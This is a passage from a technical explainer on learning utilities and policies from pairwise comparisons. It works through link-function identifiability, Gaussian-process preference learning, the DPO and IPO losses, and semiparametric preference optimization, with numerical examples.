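A finite estimate also does not prove that a utility exists. Suppose an evaluator compares each pair ten times and always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Ford's condition holds because these choices form a cycle. The unique estimate gives all three options the same utility and predicts even odds for every pair, although the evaluator chose the same way every time.

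### An unknown link loses the scale but keeps more than the order

If a researcher does not know F, the scale of the utility is as arbitrary as its level. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C are doubled to 2, 1 and 0, and the logistic curve is stretched to twice its width, so that F₂(d) = F(d/2). A still beats B 62% of the time and C 73% of the time, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the new description from the old one. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degrees of different sizes, but if one temperature rise is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

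Losing the scale affects policy training if the engineer has fixed λ, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With λ = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives each answer probability one third, the original utilities lead to a policy that answers A 67% of the time. Doubling the utilities raises this to 87%, although they still describe the same evaluator. Kallus avoids this problem by limiting how far the policy may move on average, instead of fixing λ. Under a fixed limit, the best policy stays the same if all utilities are multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added for each prompt, so it is enough to recover the utility up to these two changes.

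If the link function F is strictly increasing and the same for every pair, two pairs with equal choice probabilities have equal utility gaps. For example, if A beats B 62% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time, B's utility is exactly halfway between those of A and C, whatever the shape of F. From the order alone, we would know only that B's utility is somewhere between the other two.

If one answer beats A 62% of the time, another beats that one 62% of the time, and so on, the answers are evenly spaced in utility. The win rates between answers several steps apart then show the shape of the link function. The table compares the win rates that a logistic and a normal link would produce if both gave 62% for one step.

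| Steps apart | Logistic link | Normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The ruler can tell the two links apart in principle, but telling 73.1% from 73.4% would take a very large sample.

With only a few options, comparisons determine the utility only loosely. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 78% of the time. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) must be below 0.5, because the gap from A to B must exceed the gap from B to C. Any value between 0 and 0.5 fits, because some increasing curve from utility gaps to win rates passes through the required points. Each further option adds more such inequalities and narrows the range.

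Kallus gives a condition under which the range narrows to a single possibility. If a rival utility with its own link also explains all the choices, then each utility assigns equal gaps to pairs with the same win rate and larger gaps to pairs with higher win rates. The true gap must therefore be a non-decreasing function m of the rival's gap, and it remains to show that m is a straight line.

Triples of answers make this possible, because gaps add up. Take three answers to one prompt for which the rival utility has a gap of r between the first and second and a gap of s between the second and third. Its gap between the first and third is r + s. The true gaps must add up in the same way, so

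m(r) + m(s) = m(r + s)

This rules out most candidates for m. If m cubed its input, for example, two rival gaps of 1 would each correspond to a true gap of 1, but the combined rival gap of 2 would correspond to a true gap of 8 instead of 1 + 1 = 2. The equation is Cauchy's functional equation, and the only non-decreasing functions that satisfy it throughout an interval around zero are straight lines through zero.

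Kallus's Theorem 3 therefore assumes enough overlapping triples to impose the equation everywhere. For every gap r that a rival utility can produce and every gap s below some fixed threshold, there must be a prompt with three answers separated by r and s, as long as r + s is also within the rival's range. All three pairs must have a chance of appearing in the data. Small values of s are enough because small steps can add up to any larger gap. If the condition holds for every rival the researcher considers, each rival that fits the data equals the true utility up to one overall scale and a constant for each prompt.

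The three pairs can come from different evaluators on different days, so no evaluator has to see three answers at once. Two possible answers per prompt are too few, because Kallus can then establish only that reversing the sign of a gap reverses the sign of m's result. If a language model generates both answers independently, any two answers it can produce have some chance of forming a pair. It is harder to ensure that gaps of every size occur. A single prompt with a short list of answers cannot provide them all, but a large collection of prompts might if they all share one link.

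That condition fails if poems are harder to judge than arithmetic, because a 62% win rate between two poems then reflects a larger gap in utility than the same rate between two solutions. Kallus considers a weaker model in which the noise can vary from pair to pair, and the better answer need only be at least as likely to be chosen as the worse one. Under this model, equal probabilities don't imply equal gaps, and any utility that ranks the answers to each prompt in the same order fits the choices equally well.

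Economists have recovered utilities under this weaker model by assuming that utility is a weighted sum of a few known features. The order of enough options then determines the weights up to scale. Kallus doubts that the approach extends to much more flexible utilities, and even in the simple case the estimates improve slowly with more data. For the standard estimator, the error in the weights shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data. With a common link, other methods have an error that shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as much.

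### Why mistakes carry information

An evaluator who never errs reveals less about the utility than one who sometimes does. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, we can identify only the order of their utilities, not the sizes of the gaps. The link function from utility gaps to win probabilities is a step, so equal probabilities no longer imply equal gaps, and repeating the comparisons adds no information.

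Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, illustrate this with three functions of a point's distance r from the origin in a plane, where lower values are better. The first is r itself, which rises in a straight line. The second is log(r + 1), which rises ever more slowly. The third follows log(r + 1) until r = 1 and then jumps to r. The first is convex, the second is not, and the third is discontinuous, so an optimisation specialist would treat them as very different problems. Yet the point closer to the origin is better under all three, so an error-free evaluator gives the same answers for each, and an algorithm that relies on those answers visits the same points. Scheinberg and Xiong therefore define the whole optimisation problem from the ordering, without choosing a function.

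A noisy evaluator's choices could distinguish the functions. The table shows how often the evaluator would pick the nearer of two points if the utility were minus the function's value and the link were logistic.

| Function | Distances 1 and 2 | Distances 2 and 3 | Distances 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| log(r + 1) | 60% | 57% | 56% |
| log(r + 1) up to 1, then r | 79% | 73% | 73% |

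A researcher could tell the three rows apart without knowing the link. In the first row, equal win rates show that the points are evenly spaced in utility. In the second, falling win rates show that the gaps shrink with distance. In the third, only the first gap stands out.

An evaluator's mistakes reveal more than the order of the options only when their frequency depends on the utility gap. An evaluator with a constant error rate reveals only the order. Scheinberg and Xiong note that repeating questions can make such an evaluator effectively error-free, and that the number of repetitions needed grows with the inverse square of the evaluator's advantage over guessing. An evaluator who is right 55% of the time needs about 64 times as many repetitions as one who is right 90% of the time.

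When the link is logistic, the information in a comparison can be measured exactly. In Bong and Rinaldo's analysis, a comparison between options with a gap of d has a weight of 1/(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2))², which equals the probability of one outcome times the probability of the other. The table shows roughly how many comparisons of a single pair, based on this weight, are needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 10%.

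| Utility gap | Better option wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 4,700 |

A gap in utility takes the fewest comparisons to measure when the better option wins about 92% of the time. Small gaps take more because the sampling error is large relative to the gap, and large gaps take more because the worse option rarely wins. A gap of 5 is easier to measure by comparing each option with a third one halfway between them. Dividing the same number of comparisons equally between the two pairs cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 2.6.

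### Estimating a utility without a formula

To predict the utility of an option that nobody has compared, a researcher must assume that utility varies with an option's features in some orderly way. Many robotics methods assume that utility is a weighted sum of features chosen by an engineer. A Gaussian process makes a weaker assumption, that options with similar features have similar utilities. Chu and Ghahramani proposed a method for fitting Gaussian processes to comparisons in 2005. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues developed a version that also chooses which comparisons to request (*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, 2020).

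A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It gives the utilities of any finite set of options a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel determines how strongly any two of those utilities vary together. Bıyık and colleagues build their kernel from exp(−θ · distance²), where the distance is between the features of two trajectories and θ controls how quickly similarity falls as that distance grows. They use the probit link and fix the level of the utility by setting it to zero at one arbitrary point.

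Each comparison shifts the distribution towards utility functions that make the evaluator's choice likely. Suppose the utilities of options a, b and c each start with a mean of zero and a variance of one. The utilities of a and c have a correlation of 0.8, and b is unrelated to both. The noise in a comparison also has a variance of one. After the evaluator picks a over b once, the expected utility of a rises to 0.46 and that of b falls to −0.46. The expected utility of c rises to 0.37, even though c has not been compared with anything.

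Option a won the only comparison, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the utility gap would be infinite. The Gaussian process gives a finite estimate because its starting distribution, the prior, assigns low probability to very large utilities. With little data, the size of the estimated gap therefore depends heavily on the prior.

After real comparisons, the updated distribution is no longer exactly normal and computing it directly is infeasible, so Bıyık and colleagues use a standard shortcut, the Laplace approximation. They find the most probable set of utilities given the prior and the choices, and fit a normal distribution with the same peak and curvature there. This gives an expected utility and a margin of uncertainty for any trajectory, including new ones.

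The method uses this uncertainty to choose the next question. A comparison provides at most one bit of information, so the method looks for the pair whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the utility. It measures how uncertain the model is about the evaluator's choice, then subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the utility were known. Suppose the model gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen, but knowing the utility would almost certainly raise one option's chance to 95%. The expected gain is about 1 − 0.29, or 0.71 bits. If the model were already 95% confident of the answer, the expected gain could not exceed 0.29 bits.

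The subtraction matters because a rule based on uncertainty alone can select useless questions. When a trajectory is compared with itself, the model's prediction is maximally uncertain, but so is the evaluator's choice, and the information gain is zero. Bıyık and colleagues prove that their rule gives such a question the lowest possible value, whereas some earlier methods could select it.

The experiments tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated robot that hits a falling capsule into a basket. A simulated evaluator answered the questions using either a linear or a quadratic utility with normal noise. When the utility was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than a linear model, whose accuracy varied widely between runs. When the utility was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it. In both tasks, the Gaussian process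 also learned faster from selected questions than from random ones.

These results come from five runs per condition, and the simulated evaluator made exactly the kind of errors the method assumes. The advantage of chosen questions also depends on the test trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues selected varied ones, because random actions mostly produce dull trajectories in which the car barely moves or the robot misses the capsule. They acknowledge that with a test set full of dull trajectories, random questions could look as good as chosen ones or better.

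A study with ten people was a less artificial test. Each participant assigned scores to eight targets in a version of mini-golf. A robot without access to the targets or their scores learned from comparisons of its shots, which could differ only in speed and angle. Each participant gave 15 answers for each method, then rated that method's top-ranked shot from 1 to 9.

| Method | Test choices predicted correctly | Average rating of the final shot |
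|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear model, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The prediction scores are rough because they rest on only five test questions per participant. The ratings are stronger evidence because they measure whether the robot learned to make a shot the person wanted. The ratings also show why the linear model failed. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, so the model can recommend the hardest shot or the widest angle but never a target in the middle.

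The method still estimates a utility but assumes little about it beyond smoothness. It also assumes a known link, which makes the evaluator's error rate interpretable, and it needs features in which nearby options are similar. An engineer had to supply these features in every experiment, and there were never more than four. Bıyık and colleagues warn that computation becomes heavy with many features, and that the raw description of a trajectory usually has too many dimensions to use in place of engineered features.

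## Fitting a policy directly when the link function is known

The usual procedure fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains a policy to score highly on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that engineers can combine these steps if they assume the logistic link. The method, known as DPO, adjusts the policy until its own probabilities predict which answer the evaluator chose. It needs no separate reward network or reinforcement learning, and the paper reported that it did at least as well as the usual procedure on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

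### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the objective that the second step of the usual procedure maximises. Papers on DPO write β for the weight on the KL penalty, which appeared earlier as λ. For a prompt x, the objective is

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where the average is over the answers y that the policy π produces.

1. Find the best policy. Let Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β), where the sum runs over all possible answers, and let π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, so π\* is a valid policy. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π\*.
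2. Solve for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
3. Subtract. For two answers a and b to the same prompt, the term β log Z(x) is the same and cancels, so r(x, a) − r(x, b) = β log[π\*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] − β log[π\*(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)]. Without this cancellation, the method would be impractical, because computing Z(x) means summing over every possible text.
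4. Substitute into the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that the evaluator prefers a to b is the logistic function σ of the difference in step 3.
5. Put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π\*, and choose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

With w for the winner of each comparison and l for the loser, the last step means minimising

L_DPO = − average log σ(β log[π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)])

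The answers A, B and C again have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The factors e^1, e^0.5 and e^0 are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, so the best policy gives A a probability of 0.51, B 0.31 and C 0.19. The utility gap of 0.5 between A and B can be recovered from this policy as log(0.51/0.31), because the equal reference probabilities cancel. The logistic curve turns that gap into a 62% chance that the evaluator picks A over B. A policy with a different ratio between A and B would predict a different percentage, so with unlimited comparisons of all three pairs, the loss is lowest at exactly these probabilities.

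For each comparison, the loss depends only on the log-probabilities of the two answers under the current and reference policies, so the policy never has to generate text during training. Rafailov and colleagues recommend comparing answers that the reference policy produced. If an existing dataset came from an unavailable model, they first fine-tune a policy on the winning answers and use that as the reference. They also extend the loss to full rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, where Z(x) cancels in the same way.

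Each training step pushes the log-probability of the winner up and that of the loser down. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, note that the winner can still become less likely, because the loss falls whenever the loser's probability drops by a larger factor. The step is scaled by the weight σ(r̂(x, l) − r̂(x, w)), where r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every comparison has a weight of 0.5. The weight drops to 0.12 when r̂ is 2 higher for the winner and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 higher for the loser, so the comparisons that r̂ gets wrong have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weight, which produced summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

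### The reward inside the policy

DPO removes the reward network, but the policy still defines an implicit reward r̂, the reward for which it would be optimal given the reference policy and β. In the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 0.42, −0.08 and −0.58. Each equals the utility minus log Z (0.58), so the gaps between consecutive rewards are still 0.5.

Comparisons determine the utility only up to a constant for each prompt, and the form of r̂ fixes that constant. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one can be written as β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, the one for which Z(x) = 1. The proof requires the reference policy to give every answer a positive probability. If the policy can take any form, DPO can therefore represent any reward that a separate network could have learned, up to a constant for each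 prompt.

Changing β changes the policy but not the implicit gaps. With β = 0.5, the best policy in the example answers A 67% of the time and B 24% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1, and multiplying it by β gives the same gap of 0.5.

The link function does affect the result. Steps 1 to 3 do not depend on it, so an engineer could put any known curve F in place of σ in step 4. With the normal curve, the choices in the example imply utilities of about 0.62, 0.31 and 0, and with β = 1 the best policy would give A 44%, B 32% and C 24%. An engineer who wrongly uses the logistic curve cannot detect the mistake from the DPO loss.

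A wrong link is equally a problem for a reward model fitted with the same curve. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and the two-step procedure have the same optimal policy even if the evaluator does not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the Bradley–Terry fit has a finite solution. For the evaluator whose choices form a perfect cycle, the fitted scores are all equal, so both methods return the reference policy unchanged.

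### What the derivation requires

Step 1 assumes that every answer's probability can be adjusted freely. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer usually changes others. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which three answers have probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, where θ is the policy's only parameter. The implicit rewards of the first two answers, relative to the third, are βθ and −βθ. If their true utilities are 1 and 2 above the third, no value of θ can match them, because βθ and −βθ cannot both be positive.

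Gopalan and colleagues show that in such cases DPO selects the implicit reward that best reproduces the choice probabilities, among those the policy can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The resulting policy therefore depends on which pairs the engineer collected, and it can be worse than the starting policy even with unlimited data. If the policy can express the true reward, the weights make no difference, and DPO finds the same policy as the two-step procedure.

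The data must also cover the answers that matter. If the evaluator compares A with B but never sees C, the loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, at 1.65 to 1. The loss is equally low for the policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 and for one that answers C 90% of the time and splits the remaining 10% between A and B in the same ratio. The original objective would penalise the second policy for moving so far from the reference policy, but the DPO loss includes the reference probabilities only for answers in the data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that such losses control the ratio between two answers' probabilities but let the probabilities themselves drift.

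The derivation also treats an answer as a single choice, although a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let V be the highest expected total of reward minus penalty that any policy can achieve from the current text onwards. For the best policy, β log(π\*/π_ref) at each token equals the reward for that token, plus V after it, minus V before it. When these terms are summed over a whole answer, the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving the total reward minus V at the prompt. V at the prompt is the same for both answers.

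The cancellation works because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. *From r to Q* (2024) proves a related result for this deterministic setting, that each token-level reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, which gives the value of each possible next token. For a robot whose wheels sometimes slip, the policy's probabilities reflect an action's average value, while the trajectory the evaluator sees depends on whether the wheels slipped that time. The values of V then no longer cancel, and the gap between the log-ratios of two trajectories differs from the gap in their rewards by a random amount.

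Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for another condition, that the best policy must give the preferred answer in each pair a higher probability than the other. They point out that this condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the worse answer. Suppose the reference policy gives A 10%, B 30% and C 60%. With β = 1 and the usual utilities, the best policy gives them 20%, 36% and 44%. It produces C more than twice as often as A, although the evaluator picks A over C 73% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives when the condition fails.

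The example does not support that conclusion. The log-ratio of A to C is −0.79 under the best policy and −1.79 under the reference policy, a difference of 1, which equals the gap in utility. Step 4 uses only this difference, so with unlimited data DPO also arrives at 20%, 36% and 44%. The proof by Azar and colleagues does not need the extra condition either. Yang and colleagues are right that a policy can have a low DPO loss and still favour the answers that evaluators reject, but they acknowledge that RLHF's best policy can do the same. Their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a constraint that pushes the policy to favour the preferred answers, so it aims at a different policy from the one that RLHF and DPO were designed to find. In the example, lowering β to 0.5 would also make the best policy favour A over C, with A given 34% of the time and C 28%.

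### Near-certain preferences and the KL penalty

The proof that DPO and the two-step procedure agree also assumes that the fitted rewards are finite. If A always beats B, the gap between their fitted rewards is infinite, and multiplying the reference probabilities by e^(r/β) reduces B's probability to zero for any value of β. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more certain and has no effect on a preference that is completely certain.

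Real preferences are rarely certain, but small samples often make them look certain. If the evaluator would pick A over B 80% of the time, five comparisons all favour A in about a third of samples. With a single comparison per prompt, every winner has a perfect record, and DPO keeps widening the gap between winner and loser as long as training continues. A reward model has the same problem in principle, but Azar and colleagues observe that engineers usually regularise reward models, which keeps the scores finite so that the penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

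To find an alternative, they write a more general objective:

average Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The policy π produces y, and y′ comes from μ, the policy that generated the answers for comparison. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the first term equals the utility of y minus the average utility of μ's answers, so the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. The log-odds put great weight on near-certain wins, so an improvement from 99% to 99.63% counts for as much as one from 50% to 73%.

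In October 2023, Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses the probability itself, so that Ψ(p) = p. The policy maximises the probability that its answer is preferred to an answer from μ, which cannot exceed one, minus the penalty. The table shows how often each method's optimal policy produces the better of two answers when the reference policy and μ both produce each answer half the time.

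| How often the better answer wins | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 62% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 62% | 72% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 51% |

A large β still limits how far DPO moves from the reference policy when the better answer wins 99.99% of the time, and β loses all effect only when that answer always wins. With IPO, β controls the distance from the reference policy in every row, but IPO with β = 1 barely distinguishes an answer that wins 99% of the time from one that always wins.

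### The IPO loss

Let W(y) be the probability that the evaluator prefers y to an answer from μ. The argument in step 1 of the DPO derivation applies with W as the reward, so the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(W(y)/β). Define

h(a, b) = log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − log[π(b)/π_ref(b)]

For the best policy, h(a, b) equals (W(a) − W(b))/β for every pair of answers. One could train a policy by minimising the average squared difference between the two sides, but this would require an estimate of W for every answer.

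Azar and colleagues avoid estimating W by using the outcome of each comparison directly. They replace W(a) − W(b) with a number I that is 1 if a won and 0 if b won. For any particular pair, I is a poor substitute. However, they prove that if a and b are independent draws from μ, the substitution changes the average loss only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same. Each comparison then counts once in each order. The target for h(w, l) is 1/β in one order and 0 in the other, which is equivalent to a single target halfway between:

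L_IPO = average (h(w, l) − 1/(2β))²

Every comparison has the same target, whether the evaluator found the choice easy or hard. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes IPO as classification with soft labels, because the target corresponds to treating each recorded winner as having a 62% chance of winning. When comparisons disagree, the average target still reflects the strength of preference. If A beats B in 99 of 100 comparisons, 99 targets of 1/(2β) and one of −1/(2β) average to 0.49/β, compared with 0.12/β if A wins only 62.

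In one test, Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on three answers, using one comparison of each pair, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO came to answer A every time at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. They tested only small problems of this kind and left language models to later work.

IPO is more sensitive than DPO to which pairs are in the data. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, β = 1, and the dataset contains only A's win over B and B's win over C. IPO's target for the log-probability gap is 0.5 in each pair, and it meets both targets exactly by giving A, B and C probabilities of 51%, 31% and 19%. Adding A's win over C lowers A to 45% and raises C to 23%, even though the new comparison favors A. The new pair's target is also 0.5, but the gap between A and C was already 1, so IPO compromises among the three targets.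 *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) identified this effect. It occurs because the loss is valid only for independent draws from μ, and the smaller dataset left out one of the pairs that such draws would produce. For pairs drawn from another policy, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives a version of the loss that compares both answers with a third one from μ.

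A policy can reach the target and still favour the loser, because h measures movement relative to the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss ranks the loser first if log[π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)] is below −1/(2β). The reference policy must therefore make the loser more than 1.65 times as likely as the winner when β = 1, and more than about 148 times as likely when β = 0.1.

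### The utility that IPO implies

IPO's objective defines a reward, W, even though IPO does not assume that a utility produced the choices. Running the two-step procedure with W as the reward would produce the same policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that W always lies between zero and one.

If the link function were a straight line, F(d) = 1/2 + d, W would equal the evaluator's utility plus a constant. Under a logistic link, W keeps the order of the utilities but distorts the gaps between them. In the running example, with μ uniform over A, B and C, their win rates are 62%, 50% and 38%. IPO with β = 1 therefore gives them probabilities of 37.3%, 33.2% and 29.5%, a much smaller change than DPO makes with the same β. Raising A's utility from 1 to 10 would increase its win rate only to 83%, because A would win almost every comparison with B and C but only half of those with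 itself.

W also depends on μ. If one increasing link function applies to every pair, the answer with the highest utility has the highest win rate for any μ. Otherwise, which answer ranks first can depend on μ. Azar and colleagues give a table of preferences among four answers in which answer 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. Answer 1 beats answer 2 99% of the time but beats answers 3 and 4 only 25% of the time each. If μ produces all four equally often, answer 4 has a win rate of 69% and answer 1 has 50%. If μ produces answer 2 in 80% of cases and the other three equally often, answer 1 rises to 86% and answer 4 to 73%.

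An engineer using IPO would then train the policy to favour answer 1, although evaluators prefer answer 4 to answer 1 three times out of four. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the best IPO policy as a function of the evaluators' preferences, the reference policy and the sampling policy μ. Engineers who use IPO do not need to choose a link function, but their choice of μ partly determines what the policy maximises.

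## Fitting a policy when the link function is unknown too

In a paper released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Kallus proposes semiparametric preference optimization (SPO), which also avoids choosing a link. Unlike IPO, SPO still assumes that choices reflect a utility plus noise, but it trains the policy in ways that work for any increasing link.

### What a wrong link does to a policy

Some wrong links do almost no harm. Fitting a normal curve to the logistic choices in the three-answer example shrinks the utilities but keeps them evenly spaced, so the policy stays the same if the engineer fixes how far it may move from the reference policy. A wrong link does serious harm when it distorts the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities.

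Kallus tests his methods with a link that does this. It is the average of two steep logistic curves, one shifted to the right by s and the other to the left:

F(d) = ½ σ(4(d − s)) + ½ σ(4(d + s))

Such a curve would describe an evaluator with sharp judgement who randomly favours the first or the second answer by s units of utility. The table shows how often the better answer wins.

| Utility gap | s = 0 (logistic) | s = 0.75 | s = 1.5 |
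|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 63% | 51% |
| 1 | 98% | 87% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 98% | 75% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 94% |

Suppose four answers A, B, C and D have utilities 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, and s = 1.5. Evaluators compare A with C, C with D, and B with D equally often, and A with D a quarter as often. A beats D 94% of the time and B beats D only 75% of the time, so under any single increasing link A must be better than B. But DPO ranks B first, even with unlimited data. Relative to D, its implicit rewards are 0.94 for A and 1.10 for B. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the trained policy answers B 37% of the time and A 31%. The best policy at the same KL divergence would answer A 38% of the time and B 29%.

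The error comes from the two 56% win rates that connect A to D through C. A logistic curve converts each into a gap of 0.24, which puts A 0.48 above D. The direct comparison between A and D implies a gap of 2.76, so the fit has to compromise between the two. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a logistic fit gives the Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often evaluators compared it. In the example, A would rank above B if evaluators had compared A with D as often as the other pairs.

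Gopalan and colleagues found a similar dependence on data collection, but their policy had too few parameters to express the utility. Here the policy can take any form, so a larger network would not help. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of error by summing log-odds around triangles of answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model the sum is always zero, because the score differences cancel. For A, C and D it is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2.76, or −2.28. The average squared sum over random triples, which they call the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. They prove that a larger network can remove the error due to limited capacity but not the error due to the triangle-curl. If the preferences and scores are bounded, the logistic loss exceeds its theoretical minimum by at least an amount proportional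 to the triangle-curl.

### Reducing each comparison to one number

Kallus aims for the policy with the highest average utility among those whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most a budget κ. He assumes the budget is too small to allow a policy that always gives the best answer.

1. The best policy π\* has the same form as in the DPO derivation, except that the temperature β\* is now whatever value uses up the budget exactly.
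2. As in that derivation, u(x, a) − u(x, b) = β\* h\*(a, b), where h\* is the difference between the two answers' log-ratios under π\*, the quantity that IPO's loss also uses.
3. The evaluator therefore prefers a to b with probability F(β\* h\*(a, b)). Since F is unknown anyway, one can define G(t) = F(β\* t) and write the probability as G(h\*(a, b)).

The unknown curve G absorbs the temperature, and it is increasing because F is. Suppose the network can express π\*, an assumption called realizability. Then for at least one candidate policy, the probability of each choice depends on the prompt and answers only through that policy's value of h(a, b), a single number, however long the text is. Statisticians call this a single-index model and the number an index. DPO is the special case in which the engineer fixes G as σ(βh).

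Economists have worked on such models since the 1970s, mostly to estimate a few weights in a consumer's utility. Manski (1975) chose the weights whose predicted winners matched as many choices as possible. Cosslett (1983) refitted the best increasing link for each candidate set of weights. Han (1987) looked for weights that rank cases with a positive outcome above cases with a negative one. Klein and Spady (1993) replaced the unknown link with a regression estimate and achieved the best precision possible for such a method.

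Kallus adapts these methods to neural networks, which have far too many parameters to identify from choices. Identifying them is unnecessary if parameter settings that fit the comparisons equally well give the same policy once the engineer has rescaled it to the budget, and his identifiability theorem gives a condition under which they do. He also proves that the error in the final policy is at most a constant times the error in the index.

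### PSPO: refitting the link for each policy

Profiled SPO (PSPO) follows Cosslett. It gives each candidate policy the benefit of whichever increasing curve makes the recorded choices most probable:

L(π) = max over increasing G of the average of z log G(h) + (1 − z) log(1 − G(h))

Here h is the policy's index for a comparison, and z is 1 if the first-listed answer won and 0 if it lost. The best curve for a given policy is easy to find with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, a standard procedure that sorts the comparisons by index and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever they are out of order. Suppose five comparisons, from lowest index to highest, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third outcomes are out of order, so the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the likelihood of the choices is 0.25. A policy whose index reversed those two comparisons would reach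 a likelihood of 1.

Kallus proves that the best policy under this objective converges to the right one, after rescaling, as the number of comparisons grows. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so an engineer cannot use it to determine how much data is enough.

The objective is also hard to optimise by gradient descent, because it depends only on the order in which the policy's index places the comparisons. A small change to the network either leaves the objective unchanged or makes it jump, so there is no useful slope to follow. Kallus therefore fits the curve, holds it fixed for several training steps and then refits it. In his language-model experiment, he refits the curve every 50 steps, smooths its corners and mixes in a 5% share of the logistic curve so that flat stretches still have some slope.

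*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) uses the same alternation to rate sports teams and players. Refitting never worsened the fit to the training matches, but too many rounds worsened predictions for new pairings. In simulations with a heavy-tailed link, refitting the link once and keeping the original ratings worked best in most cases.

On real match results, the learned link improved predicted win probabilities for Premier League football and Major League Baseball only when few pairings were available for training. For professional tennis, with 2,944 matches among 457 players, it helped over a wider range of training set sizes. Yamasaki suggests that the tennis gain may come from correcting a wrong link. He attributes the gains with little data to the refitted curve toning down the extreme ratings that the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit produces.

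### OSPO: replacing the link with a regression

Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) follows Klein and Spady. For each candidate policy, it estimates how often the first-listed answer wins among comparisons with a similar index. The simplest estimate is a weighted average of past outcomes,

ĝ(t) = Σ K((t − h_j)/τ) z_j / Σ K((t − h_j)/τ)

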